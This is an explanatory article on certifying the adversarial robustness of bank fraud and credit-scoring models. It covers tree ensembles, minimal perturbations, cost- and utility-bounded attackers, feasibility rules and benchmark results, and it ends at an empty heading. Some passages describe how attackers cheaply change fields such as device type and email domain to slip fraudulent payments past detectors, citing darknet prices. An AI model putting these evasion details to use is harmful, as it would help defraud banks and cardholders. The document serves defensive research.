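# Certifying the adversarial robustness of fraud and credit models: methods, limits and what financial supervisors require

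## Fraud models, credit models and what a robustness certificate is

Banks and lenders use statistical models to flag payments that may be fraudulent and to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay. People who stand to gain from a different answer can sometimes alter the model's inputs. For example, a thief might make a smaller purchase, or an applicant might overstate their income. A model's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same under such deliberate changes. Researchers study it by attacking the model and by constructing robustness certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given record.

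### What the models take in and put out

Fraud and credit models both work on tables. Each row is a record, such as a payment or a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as the amount, the merchant's category or the applicant's income. A fraud model scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank raises an alert when the score passes a cut-off. A credit scoring model typically estimates the probability of default, which is the likelihood that a borrower defaults over a fixed horizon (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*). Lenders use this estimate to approve or decline applications and to set prices, provisions and capital.

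Fraud is much rarer than loan default. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial risk models, uses four public datasets. In one, 0.17% of 284,807 card payments are fraudulent. In another, 20% of about 1.34 million loans from the platform Lending Club ended in default. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for fraud detectors, because one that never raised an alert would still be right on 99.83% of the card payments.

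The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 on how they use these models. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what the banks reported about themselves. According to the banks, fraud models run in real time and raise alerts that investigators follow up. Credit models mostly support a human decision, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. None of the 13 lets a model keep learning after deployment. This matters for certification because a certificate holds only for one fixed version of a model with one fixed cut-off. Retraining the model or moving the cut-off means computing the certificates again.

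### Why trees, and how they reach a score

Much of the work on certifying these models concerns decision trees, because banks use so many of them. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting, which combines many trees, accounted for 32% of reported AI use cases. The next most common model type accounted for 10%. In *AI’s impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report from the ECB workshops that banks use tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from such a small sample.

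The reasons are mostly practical. Financial tables mix numbers with categories and contain missing values and outliers. According to the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), trees take categories directly, cope with missing values and outliers, often train quickly, and are easier to interpret than neural networks.

It is now less clear that boosted trees predict best. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks and tabular foundation models on up to 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. (A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes the lender's own labelled records as context and needs no further fitting.) *TabArena* (2025), another benchmark, found that boosted trees are still strong contenders, but that deep learning matches them when given more computing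 time. On credit data, Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The best foundation model had a small lead without any tuning, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 for the best boosted trees. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Trees remain the natural place to start, but certification methods that work only for trees may cover less of the market in a few years.

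A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single features. At each branching point the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and the record goes left or right. It ends in a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. A tree ensemble runs the same record through many trees and combines the numbers. In a random forest the trees are fitted separately and their outputs averaged; in gradient boosting each new tree corrects what the earlier ones got wrong, and the score is the sum

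$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the leaf value from tree $t$. The sign of the sum gives the answer.

A toy credit model with two trees is enough to show everything that follows. A positive total means approval.

| Tree | Condition | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated income up to $80,000 | −0.6 |
| 1 | Stated income above $80,000 and up to $86,000 | +0.2 |
| 1 | Stated income above $86,000 | +0.9 |
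| 2 | Loan amount up to $15,000 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Loan amount above $15,000 | −0.3 |

An applicant who states an income of $76,000 and asks for $17,000 scores −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9, and the model declines the application. The score changes in jumps, so it stays the same for incomes between $60,000 and $80,000, then rises by 0.8 with one more dollar.

### Altered inputs and other ways to go wrong

An adversarial input is a record that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gives the answer they want. The model is already trained and does not change.

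Suppose a thief with a stolen card wants to buy electronics for $900 but expects the bank to block the purchase. The thief instead tries to spend $480 at a shop in the cardholder's home state. The thief can choose the amount and the merchant but can't change the card's past transactions. In the credit case, the applicant above writes $87,000 in the income box. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that, in both settings, an attacker can influence transaction details and self-reported fields but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records, account history or the platform's internal risk scores.

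Poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data that the bank will use to train its model, for instance by leaving fraudulent payments undisputed so that they are recorded as legitimate. Drift can happen without an attacker, as when a recession or customers' adoption of a new way of paying means that the patterns in the old data no longer hold. A model can also be wrong about an honest, unaltered record. These categories overlap somewhat in practice, since a new trick that thousands of fraudsters copy will look like drift in the bank's monitoring.

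The certificates discussed here cover only changes to a model's input. A poisoned model, or one that gives wrong answers, can still have valid certificates, because a certificate proves that the output stays the same under the changes it covers, not that the output is correct.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, put the central quantity in one line. Write $x$ for the record, $f(x)$ for the model's answer and $\delta$ for the list of changes, one per feature. The minimal adversarial perturbation is

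$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x).$$

A large $r^*$ means that an attacker has to change a lot. The bars around $\delta$ stand for its size, and there is more than one sensible way to measure that:

- the largest single change to any feature (the $L_\infty$ norm), which is the only one Chen and colleagues use;
- the sum of all the changes ($L_1$);
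- the number of fields changed, however far each one moves ($L_0$).

The choice affects which attack counts as smallest. If the toy model's features are put on a common scale from 0 to 1, with incomes running to $200,000 and loans to $50,000, the applicant sits at 0.38 for income and 0.34 for the loan. The applicant could get approved by stating an income of just over $86,000, which changes one field by slightly more than 0.05. Stating $81,000 and asking for $15,000 would also work, and it moves income by 0.025 and the loan by 0.04. Either of those two changes alone leaves the total at −0.1, but together they bring it to +0.7. The two-field route is smaller by largest single change (0.04 against just over 0.05). The income-only route is smaller by sum of changes (just over 0.05 against 0.065) and by number of fields (one against two). The distance also doesn't distinguish legitimate changes,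 such as asking for a smaller loan, from dishonest ones, such as inventing $5,000 of income.

The attack budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make to one record. A certificate that covers changes of up to ε in every field also covers all changes whose sizes add up to at most ε across fields, because no single change can be larger than the sum. The reverse is not true. A limit on the number of fields changed is different because it lets each of those fields change by any amount.

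Budgets from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, scale every feature from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 is a twentieth of the range. Zeng and colleagues standardise numerical features, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. A budget can also be in money, which is closer to how a fraudster would calculate it.

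### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose a tester probes the toy model by moving one field at a time, by up to 0.04. Raising the income to $84,000 fails, and so does lowering the loan to $15,000. The tester correctly reports that the record withstood the attack, but making both changes together would succeed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that a neural network that survives one attack may still fall to a stronger one, or to one that nobody has tried yet.

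*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested three types of credit model on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, after training them on both clean and altered records. Robustness improved substantially when the attack in the test belonged to the same family as the alterations in training. This result applies only to that pairing of attack and defence, and a fraudster could use an attack from a different family.

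A certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can get this record approved. With a budget of 0.03 per field, the stated income can lie anywhere from $70,000 to $82,000 and the loan anywhere from $15,500 to $18,500. This range contains infinitely many possible records if amounts can take any value, but tree 1 can return only −0.6 or +0.2 for them, and tree 2 always returns −0.3. The highest possible total is therefore −0.1, so the model declines every one of them.

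For a single record, a successful attack gives an upper bound on $r^*$ and a certificate gives a lower bound. The certificate shows that $r^*$ is above 0.03, an attack using only the income route shows that it is at most slightly over 0.05, and the true value is 0.04. Real ensembles have hundreds of trees that share features, so finding $r^*$ exactly can take a lot of computation. Faster methods compute only a lower bound, and a record they fail to certify may still be safe because the bound may be too loose to show it.

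The same squeeze applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of records that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which someone has a proof. For any budget and any attack that stays within it,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under that attack}.$$

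Andriushchenko and Hein computed all three for ordinary boosted trees, using a random-search attack, an exact solver and a fast bound. Their clearest example is a medical dataset for predicting diabetes, with 154 test records, but banks use the same type of model. The table shows accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates, with the largest single change limited to ε = 0.05.

| Tree depth | Unaltered records | Under attack | Robust accuracy (exact) | Certified accuracy (fast bound) |
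|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3 | 56.5 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 48.7 | 44.8 | 38.3 |
| 8 | 77.9 | 31.2 | 16.9 | 8.4 |

With shallow trees the three figures nearly agree, so either bound is adequate. At depth 8 the attack fails on almost a third of the records, but only a sixth are actually safe, and the fast bound proves safety for only half of that sixth. Accuracy on unaltered records hardly changes from row to row, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed these differences.

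The ordering also provides a check on the proofs. If an attack pushed accuracy below the certified level, the proof or the code would contain a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, compares certified accuracy with accuracy under a strong attack and finds that accuracy under attack is higher at every budget.

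Certified accuracy, like plain accuracy, can mislead when the event is rare. A fraud detector that never raises an alert gives the same answer for every input, so all its answers are certified at every budget. On the card data above, its certified accuracy is 99.83%, although it catches no fraud. A certified accuracy figure for fraud detection therefore means little without a separate figure for the certified share of fraudulent records.

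### Two meanings of "certification"

In the mathematical sense, certification is a proof that a model gives the same answer on a given record under every change within a given budget. Anyone with the model and the method can check the proof, and it doesn't need an authority's approval.

In law and commerce, the word usually means an attestation by an official body or independent assessor that a product, or the organisation behind it, meets a set of requirements. European Union law has a related procedure, conformity assessment, by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. Such an attestation usually covers a whole system, including its data, documentation and the people who oversee it, and rests partly on judgement. The body giving it must also have the authority to do so. The ECB notes in its summary of the workshops that it will not assess compliance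 with the EU's AI Act, because it is not the market surveillance authority.

A model can have either kind of certification without the other. A lender could hold proofs for every record in its test set and still fail an assessment, perhaps because the perturbation budget left out changes that real applicants make. An assessor could also pass a model that has no mathematical certificate, if none is required. The question for a bank or its supervisor is how far an official attestation of robustness can rest on mathematical proofs about the model.

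## What an attacker can change and what it costs

A robustness certificate covers only the changes within its budget, so someone must decide which changes count before anyone can compute a proof. In practice, this means specifying which fields an attacker can alter, what rules an altered record must obey, what each alteration costs and what the attacker gains by succeeding. Two lenders with identical models can correctly report very different certified accuracies if they assume different attackers.

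### Mutable fields and feasible records

The description starts with the mutable features, which are the input fields the attacker can influence. These depend on the lender's procedures as well as the data. If the lender takes the applicant's word, overstating income is free. If it asks for a payslip, the applicant has to forge one, and if it gets the figure from the employer, the applicant needs an accomplice there. A lender can therefore make an attack more expensive without changing the model.

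An altered record must also be feasible, meaning that it obeys the rules of the data. Suppose the applicant in the toy example wants to borrow $17,000 over three years at 10% interest, which comes to about $549 a month. If an attack lowers the loan to $15,000 but leaves the instalment at $549, the record could not come from a real application, because the instalment should now be about $484. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) also says that attacks on tabular data need limits on each feature and realistic feasibility checks. Zeng and colleagues take feasibility into account when they count successful attacks.

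Ignoring the rules that determine which records are possible is a bigger problem for attacks than for certificates. An attack that succeeds only on an impossible record shows no real weakness, whereas a certificate that also covers impossible records is still valid, though it may be needlessly hard to obtain.

### From distance to money

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns images, where the attacker alters pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The size of the change is a reasonable guide to whether anyone will notice it, and every pixel is the same kind of quantity. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this reasoning doesn't hold for tables. They imagine a fraud detector that looks at a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. It isn't clear whether changing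 $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Nor does it matter much, because expense limits fraudsters, not visibility. A fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector won't mind that the change from $200 is easy to see.

They therefore replace the distance with a cost $c(x,x')$, the amount the attacker must spend to turn record $x$ into record $x'$. In their experiments the costs of the individual fields add up:

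$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i').$$

A cost can apply to categories as well as numbers, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. Summing the costs also differs from using the $L_\infty$ budgets common in work on trees, which let an attacker who changes one field by the maximum change all the others by the maximum too, at no extra cost. Such budgets simplify the mathematics, but they can't represent a total cost.

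A *cost-bounded* attacker will use any feasible record that flips the answer, provided that

$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The budget ε is now in dollars, but it is still the same for every record. A fraudster would presumably spend more to get a large payment through than a small one. Kireev and colleagues capture this with a *utility-bounded* attacker, who receives a gain $g$ from a successful attack and goes ahead only if the profit is at least some margin τ:

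$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau.$$

If the alterations don't affect the gain, so that $g(x') = g(x)$, rearranging gives each record its own budget:

$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau.$$

An attacker who wants a profit of at least $50 can spend up to $150 on a $200 fraudulent transaction and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one. If fooling the detector costs $400 in either case, perhaps through buying an established account, the attacker would lose $200 on the small transaction but make $1,600 on the large one, and so would attempt only the large one. A bank that certifies both transactions against attacks costing up to $150 covers the attacker's full budget for the first but less than a tenth of it for the second. Both would still count equally towards the bank's certified accuracy.

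Treating the gain as constant is a simplification. The thief in the previous section cut a $900 purchase to $480 to avoid suspicion. That change cost nothing to make but reduced the gain by $420, so cost and gain can't always be treated separately.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues tested both attackers on two public financial datasets. They set the prices themselves, partly from darknet listings and partly by assumption.

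| | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 600,000 transactions | About 300,000 home-loan applicants |
| Fields the attacker can change | 3 | 28 of 33 |
| Examples of prices | Device type $0.10; email domain $0.20; payment card $20 | Hour of application $0.10; new SIM card $10; car ownership $100; fake diploma $1,000 |
| Gain from success | Transaction amount | Loan amount |
| Accuracy with all features | 0.755 | 0.680 |
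| Accuracy with mutable features hidden | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The models were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The attack needs only the model's scores. Starting from the original record, it compares all the feasible records that differ in one field and chooses the change that most raises the score for the attacker's desired answer per dollar spent. It then repeats the step from the new record. Compared with a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack, this method usually found attacks that cost the same or slightly more, but on some records they cost more than 100 times the minimum. The cost of an attack found this way is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum cost of changing the model's answer.

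On IEEE-CIS, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. Attacks on TabNet were the most profitable and could succeed on nearly every test record. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time even without an attack. Attacks with a $10 budget succeeded on 45% of records, averaged over the three models. A new card costs $20, so these attackers could change only the device and the email domain, at a total cost of 30 cents.

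The HomeCredit profits are far larger, averaging between $400,000 and $600,000, but they deserve less weight. They are calculated as if every successful applicant kept the whole loan and repaid nothing, so they mostly reflect the size of the loans.

The same paper tests what happens when the defender prepares for the wrong attacker. It uses adversarial training, which fits the model on altered records as well as clean ones. Models trained against a cost-bounded attacker held up well against one, as long as its real budget didn't exceed the assumed budget. Their results against a utility-bounded attacker were mixed. On IEEE-CIS the training helped, but at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that hiding the mutable fields would have been better. On HomeCredit it helped little, and a model trained with a budget of $4,000 gave the attacker more profit than an undefended one. Training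 against a utility-bounded attacker was safer because it improved robustness against both kinds of attacker on both datasets. One likely reason is that it concentrates protection where more money is at stake, whereas a single budget protects a $20 payment as much as a $2,000 one.

That advice has limits because the training method doesn't work for boosted trees, only for neural networks, and gives no certificate. The evidence for the method is that the attacks in the paper failed. When the attacker could also change the transaction amount, models trained against utility-bounded attackers still did better than undefended ones, but training against a more demanding threat no longer reliably gave more protection.

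These results and prices date from 2023, and later studies have not settled the question. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, from September 2026, acknowledges that its attacks don't fully represent feasibility rules, borrowers' incentives or lenders' verification. It leaves attacks with realistic budgets to future research.

### Hiding every mutable field

The two rows before the last in the table compare an ordinary model with a much cruder defence. Kireev and colleagues replace every mutable field with zero, both in training and in use. Changes to those fields then cannot affect the model's output, so every record is certified at any budget without any computation.

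Accuracy falls from 0.755 to 0.685 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.680 to 0.556 on HomeCredit. The fraud model therefore loses a little over a quarter of its advantage over random guessing, and the credit model loses more than two thirds. On a third dataset, of Twitter accounts run by people or bots, hiding the fields barely changed accuracy (0.775 against 0.773), and the researchers concluded that there was no room for a better defence. How much accuracy a model loses by being made robust depends heavily on whether the fields that nobody can fake carry enough information. Distances between the classes can make this limit precise.

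This baseline is a useful test for more elaborate methods. If a certified model is less accurate than one that ignores the mutable fields, a bank has no reason to use the certified model against the same attacker. But ignoring those fields gives complete protection only against that attacker. The HomeCredit model with hidden fields relies on the remaining five, and the guarantee no longer applies if an applicant finds a way to alter one of them.

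A lender that either leaves a field out of its model or uses it without any defence is treating the field as either free to change or impossible to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, call this way of choosing features dogmatic, because people can manipulate most behaviour at some cost. A lender that knew those costs could keep the fields that are expensive to fake and give less weight to the others.

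### How a bank could learn the attacker's costs

Kireev and colleagues point out that a bank needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If the bank's estimates never exceed the true costs, any attack the fraudster can afford at real prices is also affordable at the estimated prices, so a certificate based on the estimates covers it. By the same logic, a bank that is unsure should overestimate the attacker's gain and treat a doubtful field as mutable. But cautious estimates enlarge the set of changes to certify. If the lower bound on the cost of changing each mutable field is close to zero, the bank is nearly back to hiding all those fields.

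It is easy to overestimate the attacker's costs, which makes the bound unsafe. The HomeCredit price list sets the attacker's cost at $1 for each extra dollar of income. At that rate, the toy applicant spends $11,000 to report an income of $87,000 instead of $76,000. At a lender that doesn't verify income, the same change costs nothing, and a certificate computed from the price list would not protect the lender. Kireev and colleagues included this rate to show that their method can handle numerical features, and they name the need to estimate costs correctly as their main limitation.

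Björkegren and colleagues measured such costs directly in a field experiment in Kenya in 2019 and early 2020. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, gives the number of participants as 1,557. The researchers installed an app that recorded how participants used their phones, much as digital lenders in Kenya do when they score borrowers. The later version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reports that several lenders in that market restricted lending after borrowers learned to manipulate their scores.

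In some weeks, participants received a small payment for doing nothing unusual, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent in the evening. The researchers assumed that moving a behaviour by Δ from its natural level costs the person $\tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$, so that each further step is harder than the last. Someone who earns β per unit then does best to stop at

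$$\Delta = \beta / c.$$

The reward is known and the app records the change, so the experiment gives $c$. For example, if 3 cents per text leads to 60 extra texts, $c$ is 0.05.

The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* lists the estimates and compares some of them with costs inferred from a survey that asked experts and online workers how they would respond to hypothetical rewards.

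| Behaviour | Measured cost *c* | Cost *c* from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 3.8 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 5.6 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 5.4 |
| Calls made that went unanswered | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Most texts received in one day | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Ten extra texts a week cost a person of baseline ability about 2 cents, and ten extra calls cost 24 cents. Arranging to receive a call cost more than twice as much as making one. Complicated measures, such as how much call length varies, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

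The researchers then built two kinds of linear rule to predict traits such as income. The standard rule (LASSO, a regression that keeps only a few features) was built as if behaviour were fixed, while the other allowed for manipulation by putting less weight on behaviour that was easy to fake. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. Some saw the exact formula, with sliders to try out different behaviour. Revealing the formula reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the other rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. These figures differ between versions of the paper (the 2023 version has 17% and 6%), but the standard rule's loss has always been at least twice as large. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because the researchers deliberately chose traits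 for which the two rules differed. They also did not test predictions of loan repayment.

The survey column is the more worrying result for a certificate because, taken at face value, it overstates the cost of sending a text about a hundredfold. A prediction rule can tolerate much of this kind of error, since it depends mainly on which features are cheaper to change than others. The appendix predicts that a rule for income built from the survey costs would capture most of the benefit of one built from the experiment. A certificate depends on the actual amount, so if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a real attacker can afford much larger changes than the certificate assumes.

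Even the measured costs aren't lower bounds, because they describe typical participants. Some participants were better at manipulation than others, and a professional fraudster is likely to be better still. The rewards on offer were also small. For a few behaviours, the estimated $c$ runs into the billions, probably because almost nobody responded to those rewards, so it is a poor guide to what someone would do for a $2,000 payment. Adding up costs field by field can also overestimate the attacker's total cost, because one action can change several fields. One evening text, for example, raises the number of texts sent, the number sent in the evening and perhaps the number of people contacted. It would be safer for a bank to assign costs to actions and work out which fields each action changes.

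A bank could start by estimating the cost of the cheapest known way to carry out each action, using its own fraud cases, the market prices of stolen cards and forged documents, and attempts by hired testers to buy them. Experiments could supplement these estimates. Loan applicants usually apply once, while the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks, but in the appendix, using a single week per person gives almost the same cost estimates on average. It would still be demanding for a lender to vary its rules at random for real applicants.

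### Gaming and real improvement

So far, every answer that the attacker changes has counted as a failure of the model. That works for fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone sends it. Kireev and colleagues treat any feasible and affordable change to a record as a threat, whether or not the record keeps its true label. This is too broad for credit. Someone who pays off a debt before applying for a loan has also changed their record to get a better answer, but the lender should want the answer to change.

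Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a decision rule by changing their features at some cost. Its classical models treat every such response as manipulation that leaves the true outcome unchanged, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) explains. More recent work, such as *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the decision but not the true outcome, from *improvement*, which changes both. Inventing $11,000 of income is gaming because it doesn't make the applicant more able to repay. Paying off a debt is usually improvement. The Kenyan experiment concerns only gaming, since sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer.

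The distinction matters for certification because the model's only input is the record. If the toy applicant's income rises from $76,000 to $87,000, the new record is the same whether the applicant got a raise or lied. A certificate that covers this change guarantees that the model will decline the applicant in both cases. No proof method can tell the two cases apart, so the lender has to distinguish them in the data, for example by recording verified income and stated income as separate fields. It can then certify that changes to stated income have no effect on the decision, while still letting verified income affect it. For some changes, the lender may want the opposite guarantee, called certified recourse, that a specified improvement will lead to approval.

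Sorting fields into two lists won't always be enough. An applicant can clear a credit-card balance with money from a friend, apply for the loan, and run the balance up again the following week. Kireev and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone transfers a car into the applicant's name for the application period and takes it back afterwards. A real improvement in the applicant's finances could change the same fields, but these tricks leave the applicant no better able to repay. Averaging the card balance over a year would make the first trick more expensive, because the applicant would have to keep the balance low for longer.

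A lender therefore has to know which changes affect repayment to decide what belongs in the budget. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states that all changes can be treated as gaming only if no feature is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. Few credit models could meet this condition, because debt and income plainly affect whether people repay. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that handling such effects requires causal assumptions. Records of past loans show that borrowers with low balances repay more often, but they can't by themselves show whether lowering a particular applicant's balance would make repayment more likely.

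## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

Once a lender has decided which fields an attacker can change and how far, the most direct way to measure a model's robustness is to attack it. A tester takes records with known outcomes, searches for permitted changes that reverse the model's decision, and counts how often the search succeeds. This works on any model, including those for which computing certificates is impractical. But the result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the search, and two tests of the same model can give opposite results.

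### How a test runs

The tester first has to choose which records to attack. A fraudster has no reason to alter a payment that the model already lets through. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks on tabular data, therefore attacks only records that the model gets right and whose answer somebody would want to reverse, such as loans correctly marked as likely to default. For each record, the attack searches for a change that flips the model's answer, and stops when it finds one or runs out of steps. The attempt counts as a failure if the altered record breaks the rules of the data.

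Published tests measure an attack's success either as the share of previously caught fraud that now gets past the detector or as the drop in the share of all fraud that the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 fraudulent payments and an attack gets 40 of those 80 past it. The attack's success rate is 50% by the first measure, while by the second the detector's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%.

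*TabAttackBench* (2025) reports that attacks that limit the largest change to any one field succeed more often, while attacks that limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered records (the $L_2$ norm) make subtler and more realistic changes.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much information about the model they require. Gradient-based attacks calculate how fast the model's score rises or falls as each field changes, then move the fields in the direction that helps the attacker, in one step or many. This requires access to the model's internals, which a bank's own testers have but an outside fraudster usually doesn't. Score-based attacks need only the score that the model returns for each record the attacker submits. Decision-only attacks need only the decision, such as approve or decline.

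Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on trees. In the toy model, the score is the same at an income of $76,000 as at $76,001, so its slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the score jumps and the slope is undefined. A gradient attack on a tree ensemble will therefore fail on almost every record, whether or not the model is robust. Zeng and colleagues don't count such runs as tests of their tree model and instead evaluate it with score-based and decision-only attacks.

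Another way round the problem is to attack a stand-in, such as a neural network trained on similar data, and then try the altered records on the real model. Paladini et al. (2023) note that records altered to fool one model usually fool similar models too. However, the reliability of this test depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real model.

### Why accuracy hides a successful attack

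In a hypothetical set of 100,000 card payments, 170 are fraudulent. A detector raises 300 alerts, of which 130 are correct. It misses 40 frauds and wrongly flags 170 legitimate payments, so its accuracy is 99.79%. If fraudsters alter their payments and get 100 of the 130 detected frauds past the detector, its accuracy falls only to 99.69%, although it now catches 30 frauds instead of 130.

Recall, the share of frauds that the detector catches, also falls from 76% to 18%, and precision, the share of alerts that are correct, falls from 43% to 15%. Both depend on the cut-off at which the bank raises an alert, since a lower cut-off catches more fraud but also causes more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of frauds in the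 data, here 0.0017.

The same problem occurs in credit. Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network, TabNet, to resist attacks on Lending Club loans. Its accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 65.6% for the ordinary version, because it predicted that every loan would be repaid, and about 80% of the loans in the data were.

### The same attack under four sets of rules

FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how much a model's measured robustness depends on how the test handles impossible records and fields the attacker can't control. It uses four datasets: real card payments, online transactions (IEEE-CIS), Lending Club loans and simulated card payments (Sparkov). The models are a small neural network, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees), and a blend that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression. Zeng and colleagues sampled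 a tenth of each dataset, held out a fifth of that sample for testing, and ran everything three times with different random seeds.

The main comparison uses a gradient-based attack on the undefended neural network. The budget is ε = 0.1 in standardised feature space, or a tenth of a standard deviation. On the Lending Club subset in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, that would be about $6,200 of annual income or $840 of the loan amount. The attack runs under four protocols:

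- Unconstrained: the attack can change any field within the budget, even if the result is an impossible record.
- Filtered afterwards: the tester runs the same attack and then removes the altered records that break the rules.
- Constraints enforced: the attack repairs the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, rate and term.
- Constraints enforced and fields frozen: the attack also leaves alone any field outside the attacker's control, such as credit-bureau data.

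A feasible flip is an altered record that changes the model's answer and obeys all the benchmark's rules. The counts below are averages over the three runs.

| Protocol | Lending Club: feasible flips | PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible flips | PR-AUC | Sparkov: feasible flips | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 |
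| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 |
| Constraints enforced | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| Constraints enforced, fields frozen | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 | 13.0 | 0.501 |

The table omits the real card payments because their fields are anonymised, so there are no meaningful rules to enforce. Filtering made no difference on that data.

On Lending Club, the unconstrained attack changes the instalment independently of the loan amount, so nearly every loan it produces is impossible. Filtering those out leaves 3.7 feasible flips among roughly 26,800 test loans, which makes the model look almost perfectly safe. An attack that recalculates the instalment as it goes finds thousands of feasible flips with the same budget, so the low count reflected how rarely the first attack produced valid loans.

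Freezing fields then has opposite effects on the two real datasets. It cuts the feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS but raises them from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 on Lending Club. Zeng and colleagues report that 73.2% of the Lending Club flips were feasible before freezing, which implies about 2,830 flips in all, so freezing left the total unchanged and made every flip valid. This is probably because the repair step covered only the instalment. The attack could still break other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, and freezing the bureau fields removes many opportunities to break them. The attack still flips as many decisions because changing the fields that borrowers control is enough to change the model's answer.

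On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips before freezing and 4.3 after. The model there depends mostly on fields the attacker can't change. Zeng and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on for its predictions.

However, the 4.3 shouldn't reassure a bank too much. The neural network receives each categorical feature as a set of columns with a single 1 and the rest 0s, and the repair step sets the largest value back to 1 and the others to 0. If the limit of 0.1 also applies to these columns, as the description of the attack implies, the original category keeps a value of at least 0.9, so the repair step always restores it and the attacker can never switch to another device or card type. Yet many of the attacks that Kireev and colleagues ran on the same dataset succeeded by changing only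 the device and the email domain. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a first stress test and leave attacks with realistic costs to later work.

The Lending Club count has a different problem because it includes any change in the model's classification. Some of the 2,832.3 may be good borrowers whom the attack pushed into the default class, which no applicant would want.

### How the choice of attack changes the verdict

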